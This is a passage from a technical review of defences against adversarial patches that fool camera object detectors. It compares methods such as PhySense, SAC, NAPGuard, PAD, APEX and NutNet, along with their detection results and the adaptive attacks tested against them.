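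Man and colleagues found that about five frames were enough, which they equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second. This figure covers the time needed to collect the frames but excludes computation. Their test videos ran at five frames per second, so five frames covered 0.8 seconds of movement from first to last. Boxes move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the network might need more frames from a faster camera to tell a car from a pedestrian.

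On real driving videos, PercepGuard caught more than 99 per cent of the patches that were not designed to evade it, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. Adaptive patches of 60 × 60 pixels reduced the detection rate to about 86 per cent. When Man and colleagues added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative velocity, the detection rate against such patches was 99 per cent. That result came from simulated videos, so the difference cannot be attributed to the extra information alone.

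Other groups obtained less favourable results. *FlyTrap* (2025), which attacks cameras that follow a moving target, adapted PercepGuard to that task and took the defence into account when designing the attack. PercepGuard then detected only 2.8 per cent of attacks on average, below its original false alarm rate. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) shifts an object's boxes only slightly, to mislead the vehicle about where the object is heading. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes. Neither attack is the kind of mislabelling PercepGuard was designed to detect, but both show that an attacker can keep an object's movement plausible.

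*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses the weakness of relying on boxes alone by combining several kinds of evidence. It estimates an object's size in three dimensions, examines its surface texture, and analyses its behaviour and its interactions with other road users. If a patch makes the detector label a truck as a pedestrian, the truck is still several metres long, and the driver behind it still keeps a distance. A statistical model uses this evidence to label each object, then compares that label with the detector's.

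PhySense detected over 99 per cent of mislabelled objects in tests on three datasets, with false alarm rates between 0 and about 5 per cent. It took 37 milliseconds per input on average, less than half the time of the Grad-CAM filter, though it ran on newer hardware. The main stages had taken about 70 milliseconds in total before Yu and colleagues ran parts of the work in parallel. In a simulator, the remaining delay moved the vehicle less than 3 cm from its normal path on average. A signature-independent check can therefore be fast if it avoids running the detector dozens of times on the same image.

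Yu and colleagues also attacked their own defence, PhySense. Because parts of it do not provide usable gradients, they searched for patches with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects the best candidates. With their most successful strategy, 12 per cent of the patches got past PhySense at least once. They acknowledge that an attacker with more time and computing power could do better. On their data, PercepGuard detected 95.9 per cent of attacks but had a false alarm rate of 23.3 per cent, far above the 5 per cent its designers had measured. Feng and colleagues tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences and obtained an F1 score of 0.781, close to the 0.812 to 0.834 of their own defence.

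In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) check an object's parts against its label. They report that adaptive attacks on this defence need perturbations 30 times stronger than earlier attacks on object tracking needed.

PercepGuard and PhySense are faster than region growing partly because they only check the label of an object that the detector has already found. Man and colleagues point out that consistency checks like these do not work against hiding attacks when they use a single type of sensor, because an object without a box has no track to examine. Region growing handles hiding attacks by starting from a small part of the image and widening the view until the detector produces a box for the hidden person. On a vehicle, a second type of sensor could also reveal an object that the camera's detector has missed.

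Several cameras with overlapping views offer another way to check consistency. *AD$^2$* (2026) combines images from three cameras at two successive moments and trains a classifier to recognise attacks from inconsistencies between the images. The training images are labelled as clean or attacked, so the method also depends on examples of attacks, and how well it handles unknown attacks depends on what the classifier learns from those examples.

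## Models trained to recognise known patches

Liang and colleagues had to notice the high Grad-CAM scores before they could build a filter on them. A neural network can learn a signature by itself if it trains on enough images with the patches marked. The designer doesn't have to identify a trait, but does have to choose which patches to train it on.

Three well-known defences are trained to recognise known patches. Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the object detector, SAC outlines patches pixel by pixel and removes them, and NAPGuard is a separate detector that draws boxes around patches. Each needs at most one extra network pass per image, so all three are fast.

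### Ad-YOLO: the patch as one more class

*Adversarial YOLO* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2021) treats the patch as another object to detect. Its detector, Ad-YOLO, adds a patch class to YOLOv2 and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 20 object classes, the output for each candidate box grows from 25 numbers to 26, which adds almost no computing time.

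Ad-YOLO is trained on images in which a person wearing a patch has two labels, "person" and "patch". The network learns to report both, even though the boxes overlap, and does not remove the patch.

To create the example patches, Ji and colleagues trained an ordinary YOLOv2, made patches against it with the method of Thys and colleagues, added those patches to the training images, and retrained the detector. Three such cycles produced four versions of the detector. They attacked each version five times from different starting pixels and saved ten patches during each attack, for a total of 200. Patches made against the same version looked alike but very different from those made against other versions. They trained Ad-YOLO on 160 of the patches.

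On new photographs, Ad-YOLO's AP for people was 78.70 with the training patches and 77.82 with the 40 patches held back for testing. This small difference is weak evidence of how Ad-YOLO would perform against unknown attacks, because all 200 patches came from the same 20 attacks. A held-back patch may be a slightly earlier or later stage of one used in training.

Ji and colleagues also made new patches against Ad-YOLO. These lowered its AP for people from 86.91 to 80.31, while the same method lowered the AP of an ordinary YOLOv2 from 88.13 to 33.93. The retrained detectors without a patch class reached 61.65 at best. The patch class may have helped because this attack lowers object confidence and Ad-YOLO counts the patch as an object, so the attack has to hide both the patch and the person. An attack that let the detector find the patch and suppressed only the boxes that fit the person would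 be a harder test of Ad-YOLO.

### SAC: outlining the patch and blacking it out

*Segment and Complete* (SAC; Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) keeps the defence separate from the detector. SAC first runs a segmenter, a network that classifies each pixel as part of a patch or not. It then paints the patch black and passes the image to the unmodified detector.

The segmenter trains in two stages. For the first, Liu and colleagues made 55,000 attacked images with 100 × 100 pixel patches for each of two datasets, COCO (everyday photographs) and xView (overhead views). The segmenter learned to reproduce the patches' outlines.

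The second stage makes new patches during training, each optimised to mislead the segmenter itself:

$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_{P} \; \mathcal{L}\big(S(A(x, l, P)),\, M\big)$$

Here $A(x, l, P)$ is the image $x$ with patch $P$ pasted at location $l$, $S$ is the segmenter, $M$ is the true outline, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the segmenter's error over all pixels. The segmenter then trains on these patched images and clean ones. This stage takes less computation because it does not involve the object detector, though it still took about eight hours on ten graphics cards for COCO.

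If the segmenter finds only part of a patch, the rest may still hide the person. SAC therefore has a further step, called shape completion, which assumes that the patch is a square with sides of $s$ pixels. The program compares the segmenter's mask $\hat{M}$ with every possible square $Q$ of that size and blacks out each square for which

$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, Q)}{s^2} \leq \gamma$$

The distance $d_H$ is the number of pixels on which the mask and the square differ. Suppose a patch covers 10,000 pixels, and the segmenter misses 1,500 of them and wrongly marks 200 others. The distance is then 1,700 pixels, or 17 per cent of the patch's area. If $\gamma$ is 0.2, the true square passes the test and SAC covers the whole patch, along with any neighbouring squares that also pass. The patch's size is unknown in practice, so SAC tries several sizes. It starts with a low $\gamma$ and raises it until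 some square passes. If none has passed when $\gamma$ reaches a limit, SAC treats the image as clean.

Liu and colleagues measured what each step contributes when the attacker targets both the segmenter and the detector. Averaged over all COCO classes, the unprotected detector's AP was 49.0 on clean images and 14.4 on images with 100 × 100 pixel patches. A segmenter trained only on the 55,000 stored images raised AP on the patched images to 18.7. The second training stage, which uses patches made to exploit the segmenter's current weaknesses, provided most of the protection, raising AP to 40.5. Shape completion raised it to 44.0.

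SAC also kept an AP above 40 on COCO against two optimisation methods it had not trained on. However, the attacks in these tests optimised a separate patch for each image and had no term for smoothness or printability, unlike the method of Thys and colleagues. The only test on photographs of printed patches used APRICOT, the earlier dataset of 60 patches made for appearing attacks. After training on 54 of them, SAC reduced the attack success rate on the other six from 7.97 per cent (11 of 138 photographs) to 2.17 per cent (3 of 138).

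### NAPGuard: finding patches that look natural

*NAPGuard*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, focuses on natural-looking patches. They trained a version of YOLOv5 to detect a single class, "patch", using 5,617 images from GAP, the earlier dataset of 25 patches, 15 of which look natural.

Their starting point is that a patch's effect lies mainly in its fine detail, and that in a natural-looking patch this detail resembles the surroundings. A detector that has learned to look for unusual roughness will miss it. Wu and colleagues therefore also train on a sharpened copy of each image:

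$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

The Laplacian, $\nabla^2 x$, measures how each pixel differs from its neighbours. In a row of pixels with the values 10, 10, 20 and 20, the Laplacian is 10 at the second pixel and −10 at the third. Sharpening subtracts the Laplacian, so these two pixels become 0 and 30, and the step between them grows from 10 to 30. Sharpening also roughens the patch's surroundings, which makes roughness a less useful clue.

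Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$L = (1 - \alpha) L_d + \alpha L_a + \beta L_p$$

$L_d$ is the detection error on the original image, and $L_a$ is the error on the sharpened copy. $L_p$ is the difference between the network's internal features for the two versions. Keeping it small favours features that change little under sharpening. Wu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.4 and $\beta$ to 10.

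When NAPGuard checks a new image, it first blurs the regions with the strongest coarse structure, which Wu and colleagues associate with natural content. The blurring improves detection only slightly. A plain single-class detector scored an average AP of 52.09 for finding natural-looking patches. The changes to training added 38.01 points, the blurring added 1.14 when used alone, and the complete method reached 91.00.

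Ad-YOLO scored 30.76 with the same type of network and the same attacked images. Wu and colleagues attribute its lower score to having to learn all the other classes at the same time. These scores measure only how well a defence finds patches, and a detector may still miss the person after the patch is removed.

### Two patches left out of training

Zheng and colleagues tested how much these defences depend on their training examples. They measured the AP for people with each defence as originally trained, then again after retraining it on the training part of their set of 94 patches. They left out two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, which bend the patch during optimisation to imitate cloth. To treat the defences alike, they painted over the patches that Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard found, as SAC does. This differs slightly from Ad-YOLO's original design.

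| Defence | AdvCloak: before → after | AdvTshirt: before → after | Mean gain on five attacks included in retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.17 → 71.29 | 34.27 → 64.47 | 12.9 |
| Ad-YOLO | 18.29 → 22.36 | 8.19 → 37.53 | 6.6 |
| NAPGuard | 52.21 → 73.16 | 50.21 → 70.89 | 9.4 |

All the scores rose, including those for the two excluded attacks. Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.09 points, but the average was 9.6 on the included attacks and 28.7 on the excluded ones. The gain was larger on the excluded attacks mainly because those scores started so low. SAC's gain on AdvCloak alone accounts for about a fifth of the total improvement.

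The scores after retraining give a better idea of how well the defences generalise. NAPGuard scored 85 to 86 on the included attacks, 12 to 15 points more than on the excluded ones. Ad-YOLO scored at least 70 on every included attack but still failed against AdvCloak, scoring only 22. SAC did about as well on AdvCloak as on the included attack it handled worst.

SAC probably scored low at first because it had been trained on patches with no limit on pixel-level noise, whereas patches meant for printing are usually smoother. NAPGuard had an advantage at the start because GAP contains one patch from each of the two excluded methods. If those patches were in GAP's training split, neither attack was entirely new to the original NAPGuard.

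The excluded attacks still resembled some of the retrained models' training data, which included many other directly optimised patches, some made against the same detectors. The experiment therefore shows that training on a broader range of patches helps against related ones, but it is weaker evidence that such training would help against a completely different kind of attack.

### Which examples help

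More patches do not guarantee a better signature. Zheng and colleagues repeated the retraining with APRICOT and GAP, again without AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. APRICOT has more than twice as many patches as GAP, but training on it reduced NAPGuard's score from 52.21 to 43.85 on AdvCloak and from 50.21 to 41.27 on AdvTshirt. Ad-YOLO got worse on AdvCloak and better on AdvTshirt. One likely reason is that APRICOT's patches make objects appear instead of hiding people. APRICOT also has far fewer images than GAP.

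GAP was much more useful. It raised SAC's score on AdvCloak from 4.17 to 63.19, compared with 71.29 for the larger dataset. The additional patches made a bigger difference on AdvTshirt, where SAC scored 45.06 with GAP and 64.47 with the larger dataset.

Zheng and colleagues also question the idea behind NAPGuard. They compared the frequencies in natural-looking and ordinary patches and found little difference in fine detail. They also used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of features from a trained network. By this measure, ordinary patches were similar to one another and natural-looking ones were further from them. They conclude that defences miss natural-looking patches because these differ from the training examples.

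Patches made against YOLOv2 with the TC-EGA method are an exception that supports their explanation. These patches do not look natural, but they also lie far from the other patches, and they evaded both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. Still, NAPGuard's sharpening clearly improved its results on GAP. Sharpening may help by making the training images more varied, even if the original reason for it is wrong.

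*The Unseen Adversaries* shows more directly what happens when the training examples are too narrow. It uses simple classifiers that label a whole image as clean or patched from the features of an existing neural network. Each classifier was trained on clean images and images with one patch, then tested on either the same patch or nine others.

On the patch used in training, the best combination was right about 99 per cent of the time. It paired features from VGG16, an older image network, with a classifier called AdaBoost. On the other nine patches, AdaBoost was among the classifiers whose accuracy fell most. A linear classifier using features from a vision transformer, a newer type of network, did best on those patches, averaging 79.9 per cent on COCO and 76.9 per cent on ImageNet, another collection of photographs. Choosing a defence by its score on known patches would therefore have led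 to the wrong choice for unknown ones.

Accuracy also depended on which patch the model was trained on. On COCO, the vision transformer's average accuracy on the other patches ranged from 73 to 86 per cent. Standard ways of varying the training images, such as changing their colours or cutting out parts, improved the results by one percentage point at most, so they were no substitute for new patches. The patches were made to fool classifiers, so the exact figures may not carry over to attacks that hide objects from detectors.

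To update a learned signature, an operator needs examples of patches that the current model misses. One way to find them is to run a slow check on some of the frames.

### When the attacker responds to the update

The retraining experiment used patches made before the update, but an attacker can also make a new patch afterwards. Several studies have examined this with adversarial training, or hardening, which trains a model on attacked images until it gives the right answer despite the patch. Hardening does not require locating the patch, but like a learned signature, it depends on examples.

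In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked models that interpret infrared images. Their patch is a grid of curved lines made from cold material and worn under clothing. They ran their defence test on a classifier based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, so the result may not transfer directly to object detectors. An attack succeeded if the classifier chose any class other than "person".

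The original patch succeeded in 94.33 per cent of cases against the unprotected model. After Hu and colleagues trained the model on randomly altered versions of the patch, this fell to 15.33 per cent. They then optimised a new patch against the hardened model, and the success rate rose to 78 per cent, about 16 percentage points below the original rate. The attacker needed access to the model's internal image features but not its gradients, because an evolutionary search like the one used against PhySense was enough.

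This was a single round, and a defender could train on the new patch too. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) repeated the exchange five times with YOLOv10. In each round they optimised patches against the latest detector, then trained a new detector with those patches placed in a quarter of the boxes around people. They compared training on only the newest patches with training on all the patches so far, and tried one and three new patches per round.

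A plain grey square also covers part of a person, so each patch was compared with grey squares of the same size. The unhardened detector had an AP of 59 on clean images and 52 with grey squares. This AP is stricter than AP@0.5 because it also averages over tighter requirements for how well a box must fit. With one new patch per round and no older ones in training, patches lowered the AP by a further 10 points on average and by 16 at worst. The average covers every pairing of detectors and patches from the different rounds.

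With three new patches per round, each detector became better at resisting the patches it had just trained on, but the next detector was worse against them because its training no longer included them. Keeping all the older patches in the training set solved this problem. An operator who updates a learned signature should likewise add new examples to the old ones instead of replacing them.

Even when the older patches were kept in training, the hardened detectors only partly recovered the performance they had with grey squares when they faced patches from later rounds. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough. They could not tell whether further rounds would eventually favour the detector or the attacker, partly because each patch took about three and a half hours to make.

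Bayer and colleagues also tried the patches from this contest on 21 other YOLO detectors that had not been hardened. Patches from the second round, made against a hardened detector, generally did more damage than those from the first. In later rounds, the patches tended to grow stronger, though not steadily, when the defender had trained on all earlier patches. They transferred less well to the other detectors when it had trained on only the newest ones.

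## Defences that need no examples of patches, slow and fast

PAD, APEX, NutNet and AntiStyler are not trained on patches, unlike Ad-YOLO, SAC and NAPGuard. Each searches the image for parts that seem out of place, covers them or fills them in, and passes the result to an unmodified detector. PAD and APEX need several seconds per image, while NutNet and AntiStyler add well under a tenth of a second.

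### PAD: a patch comes from somewhere else

The defence in *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) relies on two properties that patches have because they are not part of the original scene. The first, which the paper calls semantic independence, is that a patch's surroundings give no clue to its content, whereas neighbouring parts of a wall, a coat or a hedge usually resemble each other. The second, spatial heterogeneity, is that a patch pasted into a photograph differs in image quality from the rest, because it has usually come through a different camera, program or compression setting.

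PAD measures semantic independence by mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one set of values reduces the uncertainty about another. For two windows $P$ and $Q$ of the same size, it is

$$I(P;Q) = \sum_{u} \sum_{v} p(u,v) \log_2 \frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of positions at which $P$ has grey value $u$ and $Q$ has grey value $v$, while $p(u)$ is the share of $u$ in $P$ and $p(v)$ is the share of $v$ in $Q$.

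If two four-pixel windows $P$ and $Q$ both have the values 0, 0, 255 and 255 in that order, each value in $P$ determines the one in $Q$, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If $Q$ instead has the values 0, 255, 0 and 255, all four combinations occur equally often, so $P$ gives no information about $Q$ and the mutual information is 0. The two versions of $Q$ have the same brightness and contrast and differ only in how their pixels match up with those in $P$. PAD moves a window across the image and, at each position, averages its mutual information with the windows above, below, left and right to produce a heat map.

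A separate heat map shows differences in image quality. JPEG compression converts small blocks of pixels into coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 47 becomes 5, and the program that opens the file restores it as 50. Compressing the file again with a step of 10 leaves the 50 unchanged, but a step of 16 turns it into 48. A region therefore changes least when the new setting matches its old one. PAD recompresses the image at several quality settings $q$ and measures the change at each pixel:

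$$D(x, y, q) = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} \left[ f(x,y,i) - f_q(x,y,i) \right]^2$$

Here $f$ is the image before recompression, $f_q$ is the image afterwards, and $c$ is the number of colour channels. If a patch and the photograph around it have different compression histories, recompression at the same setting changes them differently.

PAD scales the two maps to the same range, averages them, and keeps the highest fifth of the values. It then removes isolated specks and closes small gaps. The remaining areas have soft edges, so PAD also runs the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines every region in a picture without identifying it. If the remaining areas cover more than half of a region, PAD paints that region black. Jing and colleagues found that the pixels kept from a clean image are usually scattered, so they are removed with the specks.

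PAD was tested on the 288 test images of INRIA, a collection of pedestrian photographs, with the same settings for every patch. On six natural-looking patches, PAD raised the average AP of Faster R-CNN from 65.2 to 83.5 and that of the small YOLOv5s from 34.8 to 62.9. SAC, the defence with a trained patch segmenter, reached only 66.4 and 39.3. On clean images, PAD changed the AP by less than half a point.

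These tests used digitally pasted patches, which favour the compression map. On five patches and a small YOLOv8 detector, the average AP was 84.0 with the compression map alone, 78.6 with the mutual-information map alone, and 84.4 with both. When someone holds up a printed patch, however, the camera captures and compresses the patch and the scene together. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in quality between the two may then be weaker and that semantic independence matters more. Most of PAD's strength in the digital tests may therefore come from a quality difference that is weaker with printed patches.

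On APRICOT's photographs of printed patches, PAD reduced the attack success rate to 2.27 per cent, close to the 2.17 per cent that SAC reached after training on APRICOT. That is a good result for a defence that needs no training, but APRICOT's patches rarely succeed even against an undefended detector.

### APEX: searching near the faint boxes

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), address a weakness of searching the whole image at once. In a 416 × 416 pixel image, a 32 × 32 pixel patch covers 0.6 per cent of the area, and a busy background can easily outweigh it. In a 100 × 150 pixel crop around the person, the same patch covers almost 7 per cent. Their defence, APEX, therefore starts by finding the crops worth examining.

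To choose them, APEX lowers the detector's score threshold to 0.1. A hiding attack has to push a person's score below the usual threshold of about 0.5, but Wang and colleagues observe that existing patches seldom push it close to zero, so a low-scoring box tends to remain around the hidden person. APEX merges overlapping boxes, discards tiny ones, and examines each remaining crop separately. In Wang and colleagues' tests, boxes scoring at least 0.1 covered 96.8 per cent of the people in INRIA but only 80.9 per cent of those in COCO, so this step can exclude some people before the search for a patch begins.

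Within each crop, APEX builds two heat maps. For one, it blurs the crop to weaken natural fine texture, computes the mutual information between neighbouring blocks, and gives more weight to places with varied pixel values:

$$\text{Heat}(x,y) = E(x,y)\left[1 + 0.5\,\tilde{H}(x,y)\right]$$

$E$ is the average mutual information and $\tilde{H}$ is the local entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If $E$ is 2, the heat value is 2 where $\tilde{H}$ is 0 and 3 where $\tilde{H}$ is 1.

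The other is a boundary map. At three image sizes, APEX computes how steeply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel, then marks places where the steepness or direction changes abruptly. A patch that matches its background in colour may still have an edge where the scene itself has none.

APEX averages the two maps and keeps the highest 15 per cent of the values. It then uses SAM to outline regions and selects those with more than 70 per cent of their area covered by these high values. LaMa, a network for filling holes in pictures, replaces the selected regions with plausible content. A small margin around each patch helps the repair blend in.

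### What the mutual-information maps pick out

Both papers say that a patch lowers the mutual information with its surroundings, but their equations keep the places where mutual information is highest. Either the code reverses the values in a step that the equations omit, or the maps respond to something other than independence from the surroundings.

The formula suggests what that could be. With 256 grey values and a small window, most combinations of values occur only once, and these coincidences count as a relationship in the formula. If four pixels in $P$ all have different values, and four unrelated pixels in $Q$ do too, the mutual information is 2 bits, the highest possible for four pixels. Two unrelated windows of 15 × 15 random pixels score about 6.3 bits, while two flat pieces of wall score 0. A map that keeps high values would therefore pick out busy texture, much as the entropy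 filter Jedi does. Blurring reduces this effect but does not remove its cause.

Wang and colleagues address part of this problem by adding the entropy weighting, because flat backgrounds have low mutual information even without an attack. Whatever the explanation, the mutual-information map helps APEX find patches. Without it, APEX found 61.9 per cent of the patches of Thys and colleagues instead of 82.4 per cent. Without the boundary map, APEX found 93.7 per cent, but it covered too much of the surroundings in 24.0 per cent of images instead of 5.6 per cent.

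### APEX's results by type of patch

Wang and colleagues tested eight attacks on five detectors. Three of the attacks use ordinary patches, three use natural-looking ones, and two use patterns that hide people from infrared cameras. With YOLOv3, APEX raised the average AP from 34.7 to 86.4 on ordinary patches, from 20.5 to 78.9 on natural-looking ones, and from 24.9 to 67.0 on infrared ones. Its advantage over PAD was only 1.3 points on ordinary patches but 12.2 on natural-looking and 15.8 on infrared ones. PAD did slightly better than APEX in two combinations of patch and detector, and SAC did in one.

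They also measured localisation recall, the share of patches that the defence's mask overlaps with an IoU above 0.5. The table shows their results, averaged for each type of patch.

| Patches | SAC | Jedi | PAD | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.9% | 41.9% | 64.9% | 78.5% |
| Natural-looking | 5.8% | 6.3% | 45.3% | 67.2% |
| Infrared | 17.7% | 23.4% | 48.0% | 68.5% |

A defence can be poor at locating patches and still protect the detector. SAC located only 37.8 per cent of Thys and colleagues' patches, yet it raised Faster R-CNN's AP on them from 43.8 to 84.2. Covering part of a patch may be enough to disable it. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that the AP for the attacked object is a better measure of a defence's performance than its accuracy at finding patches.

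The tests reveal less about false alarms. Wang and colleagues count an error when a defence wrongly marks more than a set share of the image, and they try shares of 1, 3 and 5 per cent. With all its parts in place, APEX made such errors in 5.6 per cent of images with the patches of Thys and colleagues, 11.5 per cent with one type of natural-looking patch, and 19.5 per cent with one type of infrared patch. All these images contain patches, so the figures measure how often APEX wrongly marks too much of an image during an attack, not how often it raises false alarms on clean images. The main comparison of AP includes no clean images either. An operator who expects attacks to be rare would most need the false alarm rates on clean images.

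### Printed patches, paintings and adaptive attacks

In their physical test, Wang and colleagues filmed volunteers with a printed patch, 28 cm square, made with Thys and colleagues' method. Across five detectors and distances of one and three metres, the attack succeeded in an average of 24.0 per cent of cases without a defence and 2.0 per cent with APEX. PAD reduced the rate only to 11.2 per cent, partly because its masks covered parts of people's bodies. Jedi reduced it to 2.4 per cent and took less than half as long as APEX.

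This test did not include the natural-looking patches, on which APEX had its clearest lead over Jedi. In further trials with the same attack, the success rate against APEX stayed below 4 per cent in lighting that ranged from a dim hallway to outdoors. It rose to almost 7 per cent when the wearer's shirt was chequered.

Abstract paintings are a harder case because their shapes and brushwork resemble patches. On 1,529 paintings of people with patches added, APEX reduced the attack success rate from 71.5 to 17.7 per cent, with errors in 27.5 per cent of the images. It often marked faces in mechanistic Cubist paintings as patches. The faint boxes also help less on paintings, because detectors trained on photographs miss many painted people. Murals, advertisements and patterned clothes could cause similar errors in security camera footage. APEX also fails in very poor light, on badly blurred infrared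 images, and when a patch has the outline of a person.

Wang and colleagues made three kinds of adaptive patch. One suppresses the faint boxes, one is designed to blend into the mutual-information map, and one does both. They report that APEX restored the AP against these patches to only slightly below the level it reached against ordinary ones.

However, the attack on the mutual-information map was weak. Its loss term matches the average colour and the spread of colours in the patch to those of the surroundings, but neither determines the mutual information. In the four-pixel example, the two versions of $Q$ have the same average and spread, yet their mutual information with $P$ is 1 bit for one and 0 bits for the other. The paper also mentions roughening the patch's edges to disturb the boundary map, but none of the loss functions it gives contains a term for this.

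The extra time needed to attack APEX doesn't protect it much either. Wang and colleagues point out that adaptive attacks take longer to optimise, with each of the 500 rounds taking up to 50 seconds instead of 18. That raises the total from two and a half hours to as much as seven, which is still easily manageable for a determined attacker.

### NutNet: rebuilding the image in small blocks

*I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents NutNet, a defence that needs much less computation. NutNet is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder that has learned to rebuild only normal images should make large errors on anything else, so the errors should show where the patch is.

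NutNet cuts an image 416 pixels square into 1,024 blocks of 13 × 13 pixels and rebuilds each block separately. A patch may be a minor detail in the whole image, but it fills some blocks almost completely. Small blocks also need only a small network. NutNet has about 5,000 parameters, compared with more than a million in SAC's segmenter.

Training on clean images alone did not work, because the autoencoder learned to copy whatever it received, including patches. Lin and colleagues wanted low errors on clean images $x$ and high errors on anything else, $x'$. Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for the autoencoder and $Dist$ for the difference between two images, the aim is

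$$\min \; Dist(x, \mathcal{E}(x)) - Dist(x', \mathcal{E}(x'))$$

NutNet learns from artificial patches rather than real ones, because nobody can collect every possible $x'$. In a process called destructive training, stretched and rescaled blocks of random noise are pasted onto clean images, and the autoencoder learns to turn the results into featureless noise.

NutNet combines two masks to cover a patch. A coarse mask marks each block whose average error exceeds one threshold, and a fine mask marks each pixel whose error exceeds another. NutNet paints a pixel grey only if both masks mark it. The fine mask keeps NutNet from covering a whole block when only a corner belongs to the patch, while the coarse mask removes scattered errors in clean areas. With YOLOv3, the combined mask gave an AP of 95.1 on clean pedestrian images, compared with 91.2 for the coarse mask alone and 89.5 for the fine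 mask alone.

Lin and colleagues report that, across their tests, NutNet raised the average AP under hiding attacks from 49.3 to 72.6 and lowered it under appearing attacks from 80.1 to 2.0. In appearing attacks, a high AP means that the detector keeps reporting the false object, so a lower AP is better. Region growing cannot catch these attacks, but NutNet can, because it examines the pixels regardless of what the attacker wants the detector to report.

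Most of the AP that NutNet fails to restore under hiding attacks is lost because the patch covers part of the person. With small patches, YOLOv2 had an AP of 76.2 after NutNet's repair and 79.8 when plain grey squares replaced the patches. With patches twice as wide, the scores were 34.4 and 33.4. Results were more mixed for natural-looking patches. Against one, NutNet lowered YOLOv4's AP from 87.7 to 85.1.

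In videos of printed patches, NutNet reduced the success rate of the patch of Thys and colleagues from 83.0 to 0.7 per cent of frames, and that of a natural-looking patch from 39.0 to 1.0 per cent. Each patch had one video of a little over 40 seconds, or more than 1,200 frames, but consecutive frames are so alike that they provide far less evidence than 1,200 separate photographs.

NutNet increased the detector's running time by about 8 per cent and lowered its score on clean images by 0.4 per cent on average. The loss was larger in some tests. On all the classes in COCO, YOLOv3's score fell from 51.3 to 49.4, and a later comparison by another group found a loss of 9.2 points with Faster R-CNN.

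Setting the thresholds also involves a trade-off between defending against different kinds of attack. With YOLOv2 and the fine threshold at 0.3, raising the coarse threshold from 0.04 to 0.20 improved the AP on clean images from 86.8 to 87.7, but it also raised the AP for falsely detected people in an appearing attack from 3.9 to 45.7.

For their adaptive attack, Lin and colleagues optimised patches both to hide people and to be easy for NutNet to rebuild. When they gave more weight to easy rebuilding, the patches were nearly harmless. YOLOv2's AP on them was 78.0 without any defence, compared with 31.0 on ordinary patches. When they gave more weight to hiding people, the patches reduced the undefended AP to 52.0, but NutNet restored it to 78.6. The gradients for the two aims conflicted throughout the optimisation, so a change that helped one tended to hurt the other.

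This is better evidence than a few failed attacks alone, because it explains why the attacks failed. Still, NutNet did worse on the adaptive patches, where the AP after repair with YOLOv3 was 76.9, compared with 83.7 on ordinary patches. The attack also targeted only the autoencoder's errors, because the thresholds that turn them into masks provide no usable gradient. An attacker could approximate the thresholds with smooth functions or use an evolutionary search, as Yu and colleagues did against PhySense. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks can substantially bypass existing defences, which is a reason to test NutNet in these ways.

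### AntiStyler: removing a "random" style

*AntiStyler* (2026), by Yankelev, Hofman and colleagues, adapts neural style transfer, the technique that can redraw a holiday photograph in the manner of a painting. Style transfer looks for an output image $X_O$ that keeps the content of one image, $X_C$, and takes on the style of another, $X_S$:

$$L(X_O, X_C, X_S) = \alpha L_C(X_O, X_C) + \beta L_S(X_O, X_S)$$

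$L_C$ compares the feature maps of the output and the content image position by position. $L_S$ compares Gram matrices, which record how often features occur together. Each entry in a Gram matrix is calculated by multiplying two feature maps position by position and adding up the results. If both maps have the values 3, 0, 3 and 0, the entry is 9 + 0 + 9 + 0 = 18. If one of them has the values 0, 3, 0 and 3 instead, the entry is 0. Rearranging the positions of both maps in the same way doesn't change the entry, so a Gram matrix can describe the texture of a brushstroke without describing the scene.

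Yankelev and colleagues found that adversarial regions produce Gram matrices with larger values than ordinary regions do, and that images of random noise produce similarly large values. Their defence, AntiStyler, therefore runs style transfer in reverse. It uses noise as the style image and moves the picture away from that style while keeping its content, which changes patches much more than ordinary regions. AntiStyler marks the pixels that change most, cleans up the marked area with a series of filters, and masks it. On clean images, it sometimes masks vegetation and brightly patterned fabric.

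Faster R-CNN took 92.7 milliseconds to process an image with AntiStyler and 43.2 without it. The defence adds about 50 milliseconds, and the whole system handles just under 11 images per second. Yankelev and colleagues call this real time. It is well below the 30 frames per second that Redmon and colleagues require, but meets the roughly ten that Feng and colleagues consider acceptable for detecting patches.

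AntiStyler's settings were chosen using a few known patches, so its results on those can be compared with its results on patches not used for tuning. On COCO, the tuning images contained patches made by one optimisation method, M-PGD. With Faster R-CNN, AntiStyler then raised the AP by 15.7 points on M-PGD patches, and by 15.9 and 15.3 points on patches made by two other methods. It therefore helped about as much on the unfamiliar methods, though all three optimise patches directly.

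AntiStyler was tuned on INRIA using one ordinary patch (OBJ) and two natural-looking ones (P1 and P2). The table shows the gain in AP for each patch, averaged over seven detectors.

| Patch | Appearance | Used for tuning | Mean gain in AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBJ | ordinary | yes | 28.5 |
| P1 | natural-looking | yes | 10.3 |
| P2 | natural-looking | yes | 8.3 |
| T-SEA (two patches) | ordinary | no | 45.9 |
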